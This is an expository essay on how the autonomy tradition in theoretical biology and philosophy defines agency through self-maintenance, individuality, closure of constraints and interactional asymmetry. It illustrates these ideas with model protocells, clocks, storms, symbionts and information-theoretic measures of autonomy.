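# How the autonomy tradition defines an agent by self-maintenance, self-regulation and asymmetry with its environment

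## The question of what makes something an agent, and where this answer came from

An agent is a system that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. A person who opens a door acts, while a door that swings in a draught only moves. Philosophers, biologists and roboticists all rely on this distinction but draw it in different places. The autonomy tradition, which joins theoretical biology to the philosophy of mind, draws it by how a system is organized. On this view, an agent keeps itself in existence through its own activity and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help it last. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, gave the tradition an explicit definition. Barandiaran and Di Paolo worked on computational neuroscience and robotics at the University of Sussex, and Rohde worked on perception and action at a Max Planck Institute in Tübingen.

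Their paper begins with four cases in which our intuitions about agency are uncertain. A Khepera, a small wheeled research robot, drives around an arena; a protocell, a simple forerunner of the living cell, pumps ions out through its membrane; a bird glides on the wind; and a patient with Parkinson's disease trembles. Something moves or crosses a boundary in every case, so movement alone cannot distinguish actions from mere events. Where the movement starts cannot distinguish them either, because the tremor starts inside the patient's body and nobody thinks the patient is doing it. Effort also fails to distinguish them, since a bird gliding towards a perch seems to be doing something even though the wind does most of the work.

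### Action as behaviour with a reason

Philosophers usually explain agency in terms of mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces this approach back to Aristotle and Hume, but its present form owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who in 1957 and 1963 explained action in general through intentional action. Suppose a woman intentionally turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". To act intentionally is to act for a reason, which Davidson took to consist of a desire for some goal and a belief about how to reach it. In his causal version, which became the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action if such a desire and belief cause it in the right way.

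The words "in the right way" are meant to rule out cases like one Davidson imagined, in which a climber's wish to be rid of the man on his rope unnerves him so badly that he loosens his grip. The wish causes the fall, but the climber does not drop the man on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how to exclude such cases.

The tremor is easy to classify on this account, since no belief or desire causes it. The protocell is much harder. Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, which restricts them to human beings. Other philosophers attribute them to animals wherever they best explain the animal's behaviour, but a single cell seems unlikely to qualify even by that looser test. So if single cells act, the standard theory cannot be a theory of all action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders can read the standard theory as an account of intentional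 agency only, which makes it compatible with more basic kinds, including what Barandiaran and colleagues call minimal agency. But this leaves the basic kinds unexplained. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) makes a similar complaint about the literature as a whole, that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model struggle to give a positive account of anything simpler.

### The engineers' definitions and the words they leave undefined

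Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics did not insist on beliefs, and in the 1990s they produced dozens of definitions. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) counted as an agent anything "that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors, such as hands or motors. The chapter is from a textbook that some 200 colleges and universities had already adopted by that year, and lecturers still teach the definition. The course slides of UMBC's *Intelligent Agents* only replace "effectors" with "actuators".

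That definition depends on "perceiving" and "acting", but neither word is explained. Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, taking input is sensing, and giving output is acting, then every computer program is an agent.

Russell and Norvig would not have been much troubled by this. They treated a clock as an agent, and a calculator's square-root function too, because they saw the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and did not intend it to divide the world into agents and non-agents. They also said that outside observers set the standard of success. A cleaning machine does well if it scores highly on the measure its makers have chosen, even if that measure is a poor one. Russell and Norvig note that if the makers count the dirt it picks up, a clever machine will carry in a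 fresh load every morning and clean it up again. The definition does not require that a high score make the machine itself better or worse off.

Other definitions centre on goals. For Maes (1994), in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, an agent is a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex and changing environment. A goal may be a state to reach, a reward to maximize, or an internal need that the agent has to keep within a "viability zone". This zone comes close to the idea that the autonomy tradition would develop, but a designer can draw it anywhere, and leaving it need not harm the robot. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, also allowed goals to be internal or external, so long as an embodied system pursues them by its own actions during a long interaction with its surroundings. This definition leaves both "goals" and "its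 own actions" unexplained. Tim Smithers (1995) left goals out and described agents as systems that can initiate and sustain an ongoing interaction with their environment as an essential part of their normal functioning. But initiating an interaction is very nearly what needs to be explained, and "normal" presupposes a standard that somebody or something has to supply.

Franklin and Graesser surveyed about a dozen such proposals and then offered their own. In their view, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues "its own agenda", and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. Franklin and Graesser readily admitted that a thermostat passes, since it senses the temperature and switches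 the heating, which changes the temperature it will sense next. It is less clear that a thermostat has its own agenda, because the householder sets the dial. But they allowed an agent's goals to come from a designer, so the word "own" adds little to their definition.

Barandiaran and colleagues objected that most of these definitions are incomplete, because anyone applying them must first decide what counts as sensing, acting and having a goal. A definition of agency that takes action for granted assumes part of what it is meant to explain. This objection has less force against Russell and Norvig, who set out to provide a vocabulary for designing machines and did so, than against anyone trying to determine whether a given robot or cell is an agent.

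### Systems that have to keep themselves going

The engineers also used the word "autonomous", usually for a machine that runs without an operator or learns from its own experience. The autonomy tradition uses the word in a different sense, which comes from physics and chemistry.

A cup of coffee left alone cools to room temperature and stays there, in thermodynamic equilibrium. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, distinguishes two ways in which an ordered thing can persist. Rocks and planetary systems are conservative structures, which chemical bonds or gravity hold together without any supply of energy. Whirlpools and hurricanes are dissipative structures, which exist far from equilibrium and only while matter and energy flow through them. The textbook example of a dissipative structure appears in a thin layer of liquid heated from below. Gentle heat spreads upwards,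 but once the heating passes a certain point, small fluctuations grow and the liquid begins to roll in regular columns, known as Bénard cells, which carry heat away faster. The rolling pattern steers the molecules that make it up, and so helps to maintain itself.

A Bénard cell still does very little. When the heat stops it vanishes, and it has no means of finding more. It also lacks distinct parts with distinct jobs, since any molecule of the liquid will do as well as any other. Chemistry allows something richer, because molecules of different shapes react differently and can speed up or supply one another's reactions. In living things this becomes metabolism, the network of reactions by which an organism takes in matter and energy and uses them to build and repair itself. Barandiaran gives a stripped-down protocell as an illustration:

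A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food from outside, W is waste, and M is a molecule that joins with others like it to form a membrane around the whole system. Together, the three reactions turn one A and one F into two A, one W and one M, so each cycle replaces the A it consumed, makes a second A, and adds to the membrane. The membrane holds the other molecules close enough to keep reacting and controls how fast food enters and waste leaves.

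Every process in this system depends on at least one of the others and makes at least one of the others possible. The tradition calls such a network an autonomous system. Writers often describe the network as closed, meaning that its processes depend on one another in a circle. Matter and energy still pass through it freely, as they must if the system is to stay away from equilibrium. The protocell needs a supply of F, but that supply is not part of the network because it does not depend on the protocell.

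The network is also precarious, meaning that its component processes would run down if the rest of the network stopped sustaining them, so it lasts only by continuing to work. If the reactions stop producing M, the membrane decays, the molecules drift apart and the cycle stops, and without the cycle nothing produces M. A bicycle is not precarious in this sense, because someone could remove its wheels and store them for years, and they would still be wheels. Barandiaran and colleagues include precariousness in their definition of autonomy.

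Since such a system has to exchange matter and energy with its surroundings, the two are coupled: the state of each affects how the other changes. A cell in a drop of salty water shows what this involves. Let s be the concentration of salt inside the cell and e the concentration outside, and let the membrane leak. In the simplest model,

ds/dt = k(e − s)

de/dt = rk(s − e)

where ds/dt and de/dt are the rates at which the two concentrations change, r is the volume of the cell divided by the volume of the water around it, and k measures how leaky the membrane is. Here s and e are variables, the quantities whose changes the equations describe. The quantities k and r are parameters, which stay fixed while the variables change and which determine how strongly each side drives the other. Left to itself, the salt drifts until s equals e, and it would be odd to call this something that the cell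 does to the water or the water to the cell. But a cell that opens or closes channels in its membrane changes k. It alters the terms of the exchange, and the literature calls such a change modulation.

Beer had already modelled an agent and its environment as two coupled systems that are in general jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. This describes most behaviour well, but it makes the question of what makes something an agent harder to answer. If both systems produce the behaviour, there must be some further reason to say that only one of them acts.

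### From Kant to 2009

The idea of a thing that produces itself is much older than the chemistry. In the *Critique of Judgement* of 1790, Immanuel Kant described living things as natural purposes, each of them "cause and effect of itself". The parts of an organism produce the whole and the whole produces the parts, so explaining the whole only by its parts leaves something out. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hans Jonas found the same circular production in metabolism. An organism's matter is always changing, but the organization that keeps replacing it persists. Jonas used the term "needful freedom" to describe how an organism is free of any particular batch of matter but can never stop needing more. He also saw here the beginning of a difference between what an organism does and what it has to do, which later writers developed into a theory of norms.

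The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named the idea autopoiesis and defined it more strictly in 1972. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, which regenerate the network through their interactions and make it a distinct unit in space. A living cell is the standard example. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than factories. Maturana came up with the word during a conversation about Don Quixote, who hesitates between the path of arms (*praxis*) and the path of letters (*poiesis*, or production).

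Other researchers were building models of minimal living organization at about the same time, with little contact between them. Robert Rosen had published his in 1958. In 1971 Tibor Gánti presented his, the chemoton, and Stuart Kauffman described networks of molecules that catalyse one another's formation. Varela's book *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) was the decisive step for the later theory of agency. Autopoiesis concerns the production of material components, but Varela used "autonomy" for any network of processes with the same circular dependence, chemical or not.

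None of this yet explained what it is for such a system to act. On the website Edge, Kauffman observed that physics contains only happenings, yet a bacterium is a physical system and seems to do things on its own behalf. He proposed, though he said he was not sure, that such a system must be able to replicate and to carry out a thermodynamic work cycle. This means that, like an engine, it draws useful work from a flow of energy and returns to a state from which it can do so again. In 2000, the same year as Kauffman's book on the subject, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno kept the energy requirement but dropped replication. Their minimal agents are chemical systems that actively constrain their own boundary conditions to maintain themselves. One of the simplest cases is a membrane that pumps ions against a chemical gradient.

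Also in 2000, Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker, starting from intelligence, described agents as entities engaged in goal-directed interaction under normative constraints. On its own, this description is no clearer than the robotics definitions, because it too leaves "goal" and "normative" unexplained. But it was based on a theory of where norms come from. As *Anticipation in Autonomous Systems* presents that approach, normativity is a matter of process closure, and a system has goals insofar as its interactions regenerate or improve the closed organization on which it depends.

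Di Paolo argued that a network that only produces itself might survive in a steady environment but be unable to respond when conditions changed. By 2005 he had therefore added to the tradition's account adaptivity, the capacity to detect and counteract a drift towards breakdown.

The 2009 paper drew on all of this work. Christensen and Hooker, and Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, had tied autonomy to metabolism or biological organization. Barandiaran and colleagues instead followed Varela and left open what the processes are made of, so patterns of brain activity or social habits might qualify if they sustain one another in the required way. They defined agency by a kind of organization from which its features are supposed to follow, rather than by a list of those features. In their definition, an agent is an autonomous system that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment, according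 to norms set by the conditions it needs to keep maintaining itself.

To find out which features such an organization must produce, they reduced the rival definitions to a core that nobody would dispute, namely that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They derived three conditions from that core.

- *Individuality*: the system's own activity, and not an observer, separates it from its surroundings.
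- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system changes the terms of its coupling with the environment in a way that the environment typically does not.
- *Normativity*: the interaction can succeed or fail by standards that arise from the system itself.

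## Individuality: how a system separates itself from its environment

Individuality, one of the three conditions for agency, requires more than a boundary drawn by an observer, because anyone can draw a line around anything. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a workplace made up of a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp. It may be useful to call these things one system, but no force or process binds the lamp to the pen more closely than to a coat stand in the corridor. If agents had only this sort of unity, what counted as the agent, and therefore as its action, would depend on who was looking.

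### The regress of observers

The argument against this view comes from an essay by Hans Jonas on the identity of organisms. A made object, Jonas thought, is one thing because people treat it as one thing, and go on doing so through memory and tradition. Its identity therefore depends on theirs. But their identity cannot have the same source, so he concluded that a living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". Barandiaran and colleagues turn this into an argument about agents:

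1. An agent has to be distinct from its environment.
2. Either the agent's own activity makes it distinct, or an observer does so by drawing a line.
3. Drawing a line is something an observer does, so the observer is an agent too and also has to be distinct from its environment.
4. If every observer owed its distinctness to a further observer, the explanation would never end.
5. So at least some agents make themselves distinct.

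An endless series can be harmless, as with the whole numbers, each of which has a successor. A regress is vicious when each member must first get from the next what it is supposed to pass on. If Ann can lend Bob ten pounds only after borrowing it from Carol, who must first borrow it from Dan, and so on for ever, Bob never gets the money. The regress of observers is vicious in this way for anyone who holds that nothing is an individual until an observer has marked it off, since each observer would have to wait for another.

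The argument still holds if two observers mark each other off as individuals. Circularity alone is hardly an objection to this arrangement, because the autonomy tradition itself relies on processes that sustain one another. But if the two observers need no outside help, they together form a system that marks itself off, which is the argument's conclusion.

However, the argument shows only that boundaries cannot all come from observers. A sceptic could accept this for human beings, who do the observing, and maintain that bacteria and robots have only the boundaries we give them. Extending the conclusion to all agents requires assuming that whatever makes an observer an individual also makes any other agent an individual. That is a reasonable thing to want from a definition, but the regress does not prove it. The second step also overlooks boundaries that come from neither an observer nor the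 system's own activity. A boulder, for example, is distinct from the air around it because of chemical bonds. A positive account still has to explain where an agent's boundary comes from.

An agent need not be self-sufficient on this account. Barandiaran and colleagues add that it may need a community of other agents to develop at all, as a child does. They claim only that, once the agent exists, its unity does not consist in anyone recognizing it.

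### Processes that need one another

Their positive account starts from a set of processes, whatever these happen to be. Within that set, a network is a system in its own right if every process in the network

- depends on at least one other process in the network,
- enables at least one other process in the network, and
- would tend to run down or stop if something isolated it from the network.

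"Depends" is meant broadly here. A process X may depend on a process Y because Y supplies it with matter or energy, or limits how it can unfold. In dynamical terms, X may also depend on Y because Y sets a parameter that X needs to stay near a stable state. In each of these cases, Y enables X.

The requirement that dependence run both ways keeps the system's boundary from expanding without limit. If a plant included everything it needs, it would include the sun, the cloud of gas from which the sun formed, and whatever produced that cloud. Under this requirement, the sun is outside the plant because it doesn't depend on the plant, even though the plant depends on it. The rustling of the leaves is also outside, because it depends on the plant but does nothing to keep the plant alive.

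Something can be affected by a thing without depending on it. Bacteria in a pond reduce the amount of sugar by consuming it, but the sugar does not depend on the bacteria to be there.

An observer still has to decide which processes to list and in how much detail. But once the list exists, experiments can test which processes depend on which, by stopping one and seeing whether the others fail.

### The protocell, process by process

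The protocell from the previous section shows how this works. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, treats it as the common core of several older models, including Gánti's chemoton and Maturana and Varela's autopoietic cell. The criterion sorts the protocell's processes as follows.

| Process | What it needs from the network | What it does for the network | Part of the network? |
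|---|---|---|---|
| A → B + W | A, which C + F → 2A supplies | Supplies B | Yes |
| B → C + M | B, which A → B + W supplies | Supplies C and the membrane molecule M | Yes |
| C + F → 2A | C, which B → C + M supplies | Supplies A | Yes |
| M molecules joining into a membrane | M, which B → C + M supplies | Holds A, B and C together and limits the flow of F and W | Yes |
| Food F arriving from elsewhere | Nothing | Supplies F | No |
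| Waste W spreading through the water outside | W, which A → B + W supplies | Nothing | No |

The three reactions need one another. They also need the membrane, though this is less obvious because M appears in the equations only as a product. Let p be the chance that a molecule of A completes a round of turning into B and then C and meeting a molecule of F before it drifts away. Each completed round yields two molecules of A, so n molecules become, on average, 2pn. The stock of A grows if p is above one half and dwindles to nothing if p is below it. In open water the molecules soon drift apart, so p may well be too low. A membrane raises p by keeping them close together.

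The table also shows that the edge of the network is not quite the surface of the membrane. A newly formed molecule of W is still inside the membrane, but it no longer contributes to the network.

### The milieu

Most of what surrounds a protocell makes no difference to it. The autonomy tradition uses "environment", or "milieu", only for the outside processes that make a difference to the system. The protocell's milieu includes the food F and anything that could dissolve a membrane made of M. A radio wave passing through the water is part of the protocell's surroundings but not of its milieu.

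Barandiaran describes a variant of the protocell that brings out the difference. Suppose that the water also contains lactose, L. The original protocell has no reaction that uses L, so L is no more food to it than sand is. Now give the cell an enzyme that makes two further reactions possible:

B → D + M

D + L → 2A

When F runs out, the cell can complete its cycle through D instead of C, and L becomes food even though nothing in the water has changed. Likewise, sugar has its chemical structure whether or not anything eats it, but it is food for a real bacterium only if the bacterium's metabolism can use it.

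A system "specifies" its milieu only in the sense that its organization determines which of the many chemical facts about its surroundings affect whether it continues to exist. The cell does not create the lactose, and it is a fact of chemistry that D and L react to give A.

A milieu can also lack features that an observer finds obvious. A biologist watching a bacterium swim towards sugar can see that there is more sugar in one place than in another. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the bacterium has no access to its own movements through space. It encounters only a sugar concentration that rises and falls over time.

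Their formal definition of the environment is slightly too narrow. It covers only the outside processes that can affect the system and that the system affects in turn. Strictly speaking, that excludes the sun, which no plant affects, though it includes the light at the leaves, which the plant absorbs. Elsewhere in the paper, they define the environment by the conditions that affect the system, which includes the sun. This broader definition seems better, since an organism's survival can depend on things it cannot influence.

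### Gases, planets, clocks and storms

A gas in a container fails the criterion outright. The container holds it together, and when someone opens the lid it spreads.

Planetary systems also fail to separate themselves from their environment, because none of their processes would run down without the others. If the sun vanished, the earth would carry on in a nearly straight line. Barandiaran and colleagues maintain instead that what belongs to a planetary system is unclear until an observer settles it by convention. This is too strong, because whether a comet belongs to the sun's family depends on whether it has enough energy to escape the sun's gravity, not on an observer. In his later work, Barandiaran accepts that such systems have cohesion, meaning that they hold together despite disturbances.

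Barandiaran and colleagues group clocks with the planets: mechanical links hold the parts together, but only someone who wants to tell the time can say what belongs to the clock "as a clock". However, a running pendulum clock contains two processes that sustain each other. The swing of the pendulum lets the escape wheel turn one tooth at a time, and the wheel gives the pendulum a small push at each swing. Friction would stop the pendulum without these pushes, and without the pendulum the wheel would spin freely until the weight that drives it reached the floor. Each process depends on the other, enables the other and runs down without it, so the pair is a self-sustaining system on a literal reading of the criterion. The weight has to be wound from outside, but the protocell also needs food from outside. The brass wheels keep their shape whether or not the clock is running, but this doesn't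 exclude the clock, because the criterion is about processes and does not mention the parts that carry them out.

The Bénard cell, a rolling pattern in a heated liquid, raises a similar problem. Warm liquid rises, cools at the top, sinks and warms again, and each stage depends on the one before. Barandiaran excludes it because it lacks parts with distinct functions, but he still grants it a rudimentary kind of self because nothing outside the liquid imposes the pattern.

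He is even more willing to count tornadoes as individuals. A tornado has blurred edges, but it is a particular thing with effects that the same air did not have before it formed. It disappears when the temperature or pressure changes, and it can do nothing to prevent this. That seems a better reason to deny that it is an agent than to deny that it is an individual. Supercell thunderstorms, which have distinguishable parts and develop over time, are more like organisms, and Barandiaran acknowledges that the line between the two sorts of order is not sharp.

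*On the naturalisation of teleology* raises a related objection to autopoiesis, that non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which a reaction's product speeds up the reaction, meet its defining conditions without having any purposes. A defender can answer that individuality is only one of three conditions for agency, so a storm or a clock may meet it but not the others. But Barandiaran and colleagues also expect the self-maintaining network to be the source of an agent's norms. If a clock has such a network, they need some other reason to deny that it has norms.

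### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, propose a stricter test. They complain that circular chains of transformation are common in nature. Seas feed clouds, clouds feed rain, and rain feeds the rivers that run back to the sea, but the water cycle is not an organism. They therefore distinguish processes, in which things change or get used up, from constraints, which steer a process and come out of it unchanged. More exactly, a structure is a constraint on a process, over a time scale τ, if

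- the process goes differently over τ under the influence of the structure than it would without it, and
- the features of the structure that make this difference stay the same over τ.

Blood vessels are constraints because they carry oxygen close to every cell and keep their shape as the blood flows through them. Without the vessels, oxygen would move only by diffusion. An enzyme is also a constraint, because it speeds up a reaction and is unchanged at the end. It binds briefly to the molecules it acts on, and it decays over longer periods, so it is a constraint only on the time scale of the reaction.

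Because constraints decay, something has to replace or repair them. One constraint depends on a second if the second steers the process that produces the first. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, the cell structures that assemble proteins. A set of constraints has closure if each member depends directly on at least one other member and helps to produce at least one other. "Directly" means that the other constraint steers the last step in producing some relevant feature. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not split into two sets that each have closure. Without this condition, two bacteria at opposite ends of a pond would count as one system.

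An example with five constraints illustrates the idea. C5 helps to produce others in the group, but none of them produces it. Others in the group produce C1, but it produces none of them. C2, C3 and C4 each help to produce others in the group and also depend on others in it, so only these three make up the system.

Closure requires several constraints that depend on one another, which excludes the clock. Its wheels and pendulum constrain the energy of the falling weight, but the running of the clock does not make or repair them. The water cycle is also excluded, because clouds and rivers turn into one another without constraining one another, while the sun and the ground set the conditions from outside. Bénard cells are less clear. The rolling pattern constrains the molecules whose motion maintains it, so the liquid arguably produces one constraint on itself, but closure requires more than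 one. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, report that researchers disagree about whether such structures constrain themselves at all. Mossio and Bich think it highly unlikely that anything outside biology has closure.

The stricter test also excludes the simple protocell. Its reactions use up A, B and C, which leaves the membrane as the only constraint, and a single constraint has no other to depend on. So the protocell passes as a network of interdependent processes and fails as a closure of constraints. Barandiaran supplies the remedy in a footnote, which is to let the molecules act as catalysts as well:

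- A speeds up B → C + M.
- B speeds up C + F → 2A.
- C speeds up A → B + W.

B now catalyses the production of A, C that of B, and A that of C, so the three form a closed set. The membrane is also part of this set, because A speeds up the production of the membrane's material and the membrane holds all three together. A is still a raw material in one reaction while it catalyses another, so it can count as a constraint only if the stock of A stays roughly steady during the catalysed reaction. Barandiaran leaves the catalysts out of his main model because he thinks they would add little to the explanation.

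Closure of constraints seems to be the better account of what sets organisms apart from clocks, since it covers where the working parts come from. But it is harder to apply. For social habits, which Barandiaran and colleagues hoped to cover, one would have to find something that stays fixed while the habit runs and that other habits help to rebuild. Another difficulty is that the processes involved run at very different speeds. For instance, cells produce the enzyme alkaline phosphatase quickly, but it governs the slow hardening of bone. A description of closure in an adult mammal has to include processes that take fractions of a second and others that take a large part of the animal's life.

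Nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism, so Montévil and Mossio attribute closure only to the largest closed set of constraints in the best description available. The heart and lungs need each other, but they are not a system on their own, because the other organs belong to the same set. Boundaries drawn this way may change with new evidence about which constraints depend on which others.

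### Where one system ends and another begins

The rule of the largest closed set causes problems when organisms need one another. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* (Militello, 2019) discusses *Mixotricha paradoxa*, a single-celled organism that lives in the gut of termites. It has four flagella, the whip-like threads many cells use to swim, but it relies on bacteria attached to its surface to move. When researchers removed or inhibited these bacteria with antibiotics or starvation, *Mixotricha* could no longer move. If the bacteria also need their host, which seems likely given how tightly the two live together, the largest closed set contains them both. Such dependence can go so far that one organism becomes part of another, as with mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and now supply most of a complex cell's energy.

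If every such partnership formed a single individual, few organisms would be individuals by themselves. Montévil and Mossio offer three ways to avoid this.

Montévil and Mossio's simplest proposal relies on requiring dependence to be direct. In a group where some people hunt and others cook, everyone needs everyone else, but hunting helps maintain people's bodies only through further steps. Because this dependence is indirect, the group does not count as one closed system. This answer is sensible, but Montévil and Mossio admit they have no theoretical justification for insisting on directness.

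For closer partnerships, Montévil and Mossio propose a measurement. It starts with a small volume inside one of two cells that need each other, and K is the number of dependencies between constraints within that volume. As the volume expands, K rises until the volume includes the whole cell, stays level across the gap, and rises again inside the second cell. The points where the increase in K collapses mark the boundaries. Functions that the two cells share show up separately, at a larger spatial scale. Montévil and Mossio apply this procedure only to a hypothetical pair of cells, and it requires knowing roughly where the cells are beforehand. It also makes individuality a matter of degree. They expect a free-living cell to score higher than a similar cell in an animal's body, and a single bacterium higher than a biofilm, a community of bacteria living on a surface.

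A blood vessel constrains the flow of blood, but a single cell in its wall does not, because it makes almost no difference to the flow. The body's closure therefore holds among tissues and organs, and each cell has its own closure nested inside it. This means the same fluid can be part of an animal and also part of the milieu of the animal's cells. The physiologist Claude Bernard had a similar idea in the nineteenth century when, as Mossio and Bich recount, he distinguished an organism's external milieu from the internal one that its parts jointly maintain.

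Nesting has no obvious upper limit. Mossio and Bich accept that symbioses and even ecosystems might have closure. Closure alone would not make a forest an agent, since the forest might fail the other conditions, but it raises the question of which individual a given process serves. According to *On the naturalisation of teleology*, closure of constraints cannot answer that question because it does not identify an ultimate beneficiary. This objection is strongest when closed systems are nested, as a cell is in an animal and an animal may be in an ecosystem.

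During pregnancy, there may be no definite number of individuals. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher (2020), in *Pregnant Agencies*, note that biologists and philosophers disagree about when an embryo becomes an individual, with some putting it as late as the completion of its organs. They prefer to speak of individuation, a lifelong process, and they describe pregnancy as "not one, not two". This fits the biology well, and it means that at some stages there may be no definite point where one system ends, even though the observer has not drawn the line arbitrarily.

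Things that organisms build can fall inside the boundary. The bacteria of a biofilm secrete a sticky matrix that holds them in place, helps them exchange nutrients and protects them from antibiotics. Because the matrix depends on the bacteria and benefits them, there is a good case for counting its upkeep as part of the network. The biofilm's membership also changes. Militello describes how bacteria switch their genes for swimming back on and leave when the matrix breaks down. A beaver's dam is similar to the matrix, since it decays without repairs and the pond behind it protects the lodge.

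A hammer is different because it lasts without anyone's support, like a stored bicycle wheel. But making and mending tools does depend on people and helps to sustain those people. Barandiaran allows that artefacts might eventually have their own functions within a "wider socio-technical form of life". The self-maintaining system would then be the whole way of life, including its people and tools, rather than the carpenter and the hammer.

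None of these tests requires a membrane. The protocell has one because its molecules would otherwise drift apart, and membranes matter greatly in Montévil and Mossio's measurement because many other constraints depend on them. Martínez Quintero and De Jaegher allow the boundary to be either physical or functional. Barandiaran and colleagues go further and allow different autonomous systems to overlap in the same material, as a network of habits might overlap with the living body that carries it out. No surface in space could separate those two, and counting dependencies in an expanding volume would not find the boundary between them. Finding it would require identifying directly which processes keep which others going.

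## Interactional asymmetry: what it takes to be the source of an interaction

Anything that crosses a system's boundary involves both the system and its environment. A swimmer pushes the water backwards as hard as the water pushes the swimmer forwards, and when salt leaks out of a cell, the surrounding water gains what the cell loses. Yet we say that the swimmer swims, and we don't think the water does anything comparable. If agents act and their surroundings mostly do not, the two must differ in some way that we cannot find by looking only at the forces and flows between them.

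This difference is the interactional asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent. They started from the idea that an agent causes its own actions. But "cause" is hard to define when agent and environment constantly affect each other, so they considered two more precise versions. In one, the agent is the side that supplies and channels the energy, and in the other it is the side whose changes predict what happens next. They found neither sufficient and proposed a third account, based on changes in the conditions of the interaction.

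### Supplying the energy

The energy account grew out of work by Kauffman and by Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, whose simplest agents pump ions against a gradient. A cell powers this pumping by pairing it with a process that releases energy. Animal cells, for example, break down ATP, a molecule that stores energy, and use the energy to push sodium out through the membrane even though there is already more sodium outside. They also use energy to build the pumps and the membrane, so some of the energy a cell channels goes into maintaining the structures that channel it.

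This account classifies many cases correctly. A cell acts when it pumps ions but not when it bursts because water has rushed in, and a bacterium acts when it swims but not when a current carries it. The account also explains why a small signal can be followed by a large movement. Barandiaran estimates that a whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule and might set millions of people travelling to another country, whereas moving the same bodies by outside force would take at least a billion joules. The whisper does not supply that energy, which is a good reason to say that the travellers move themselves.

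A gliding bird is a counterexample to the view that the source of an interaction is whatever supplies most of the energy. The bird steers itself towards a perch with only slight movements of its wings, so on this view the wind would be the source of the flight. A defender could reply that the wing movements cause the bird to reach the perch. That seems right, but as Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it relies on a different idea of causation, in which the wing movements matter because they redirect the flight, regardless of how much energy they supply.

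A cliff dive has the same structure. A 70-kilogram diver falling 20 metres releases about 13,700 joules (70 × 9.8 × 20). Jumping 30 centimetres upward first takes about 200 joules from the legs, roughly 1.5 per cent as much. Gravity does nearly all the work, but the dive is plainly the diver's action.

Supplying the energy is not enough for action either, since a Parkinson's tremor uses the patient's own energy but is not an action. Energy still matters, though, because a dead bird cannot tilt its wings. Barandiaran later describes channelling energy into work as fundamental to action, particularly at the level of metabolism. It seems most reasonable to say that an agent has to power its own adjustments, even if they use only a small share of the total energy.

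### Predicting what happens next

On the statistical account, the source of an interaction is the side whose changes come first and help to predict the rest of the interaction. If small changes in a bird's muscles regularly precede changes in its flight path, and knowing about them improves predictions of the path, then the bird is the source. Several existing measures could make this idea precise, although some address the slightly different question of how far a system determines its own future.

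Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, adapted a test from economics. In that test, one series of measurements "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future. Seth's G-autonomy applies the test to a system's own past. It compares two statistical models of the system, one that uses only the past of the environment and one that also uses the past of the system itself:

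G-autonomy = ln(V₁ / V₂)

V₁ is the variance of the prediction errors when the system's own past is left out of the prediction, and V₂ is the variance when it is included. If the system's past doesn't improve the prediction, the two are equal and G-autonomy is zero. If leaving it out doubles the variance, G-autonomy is ln 2, or about 0.69. Seth found that evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy in a simulation of predation.

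Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, based their measure on information theory instead. Uncertainty, or entropy, is written H and measured in bits, and the toss of a fair coin has one bit of it. With S for the state of the system, E for that of the environment, and m for the number of past steps considered, the measure is

A_m = H(S_t | E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m}) − H(S_t | S_{t−1}, E_{t−1}, …, E_{t−m})

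The vertical bar means "given". The first term is the uncertainty about the system's present state for someone who knows the recent history of the environment. The second is the uncertainty that remains if that person also knows the system's previous state. The difference is how much knowing the system's previous state reduces the uncertainty about its present one.

This works well if the system cannot influence its environment, but it can give misleading results if the system controls it. For example, a machine might switch back and forth between two states beside a lamp that always shows which state the machine is in. The lamp's previous state perfectly predicts the machine's next state. The machine's own past adds nothing to the prediction, so A₁ is zero, even though the lamp has no effect on the machine. For systems in full control of their environments, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend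 ignoring the environment's history and measuring only how well the system's past predicts its next state. In this example, that gives one bit if the machine was equally likely to start in either state. But choosing between the two measures requires already knowing which side controls the other, which a measure of asymmetry should help determine.

Experiments can remove this ambiguity. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure for cases where the interaction structure is known. Albantakis (2021) explains in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that such measures replace the observed frequencies of states with the results of deliberately putting the system into each of its possible states. Switching the machine would change the lamp, but switching the lamp by hand would not affect the machine.

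Even then, the two sides sometimes determine an outcome only in combination. Suppose a system will be "on" at the next step exactly when its present state differs from the environment's, and both are equally likely to be on or off. Neither state alone gives any information about the system's next state, but together they determine it completely. A₁ assigns the system a full bit, and it assigns the environment a full bit too if we exchange their roles in the calculation. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that in such cases nobody can attribute the effect to either side alone.

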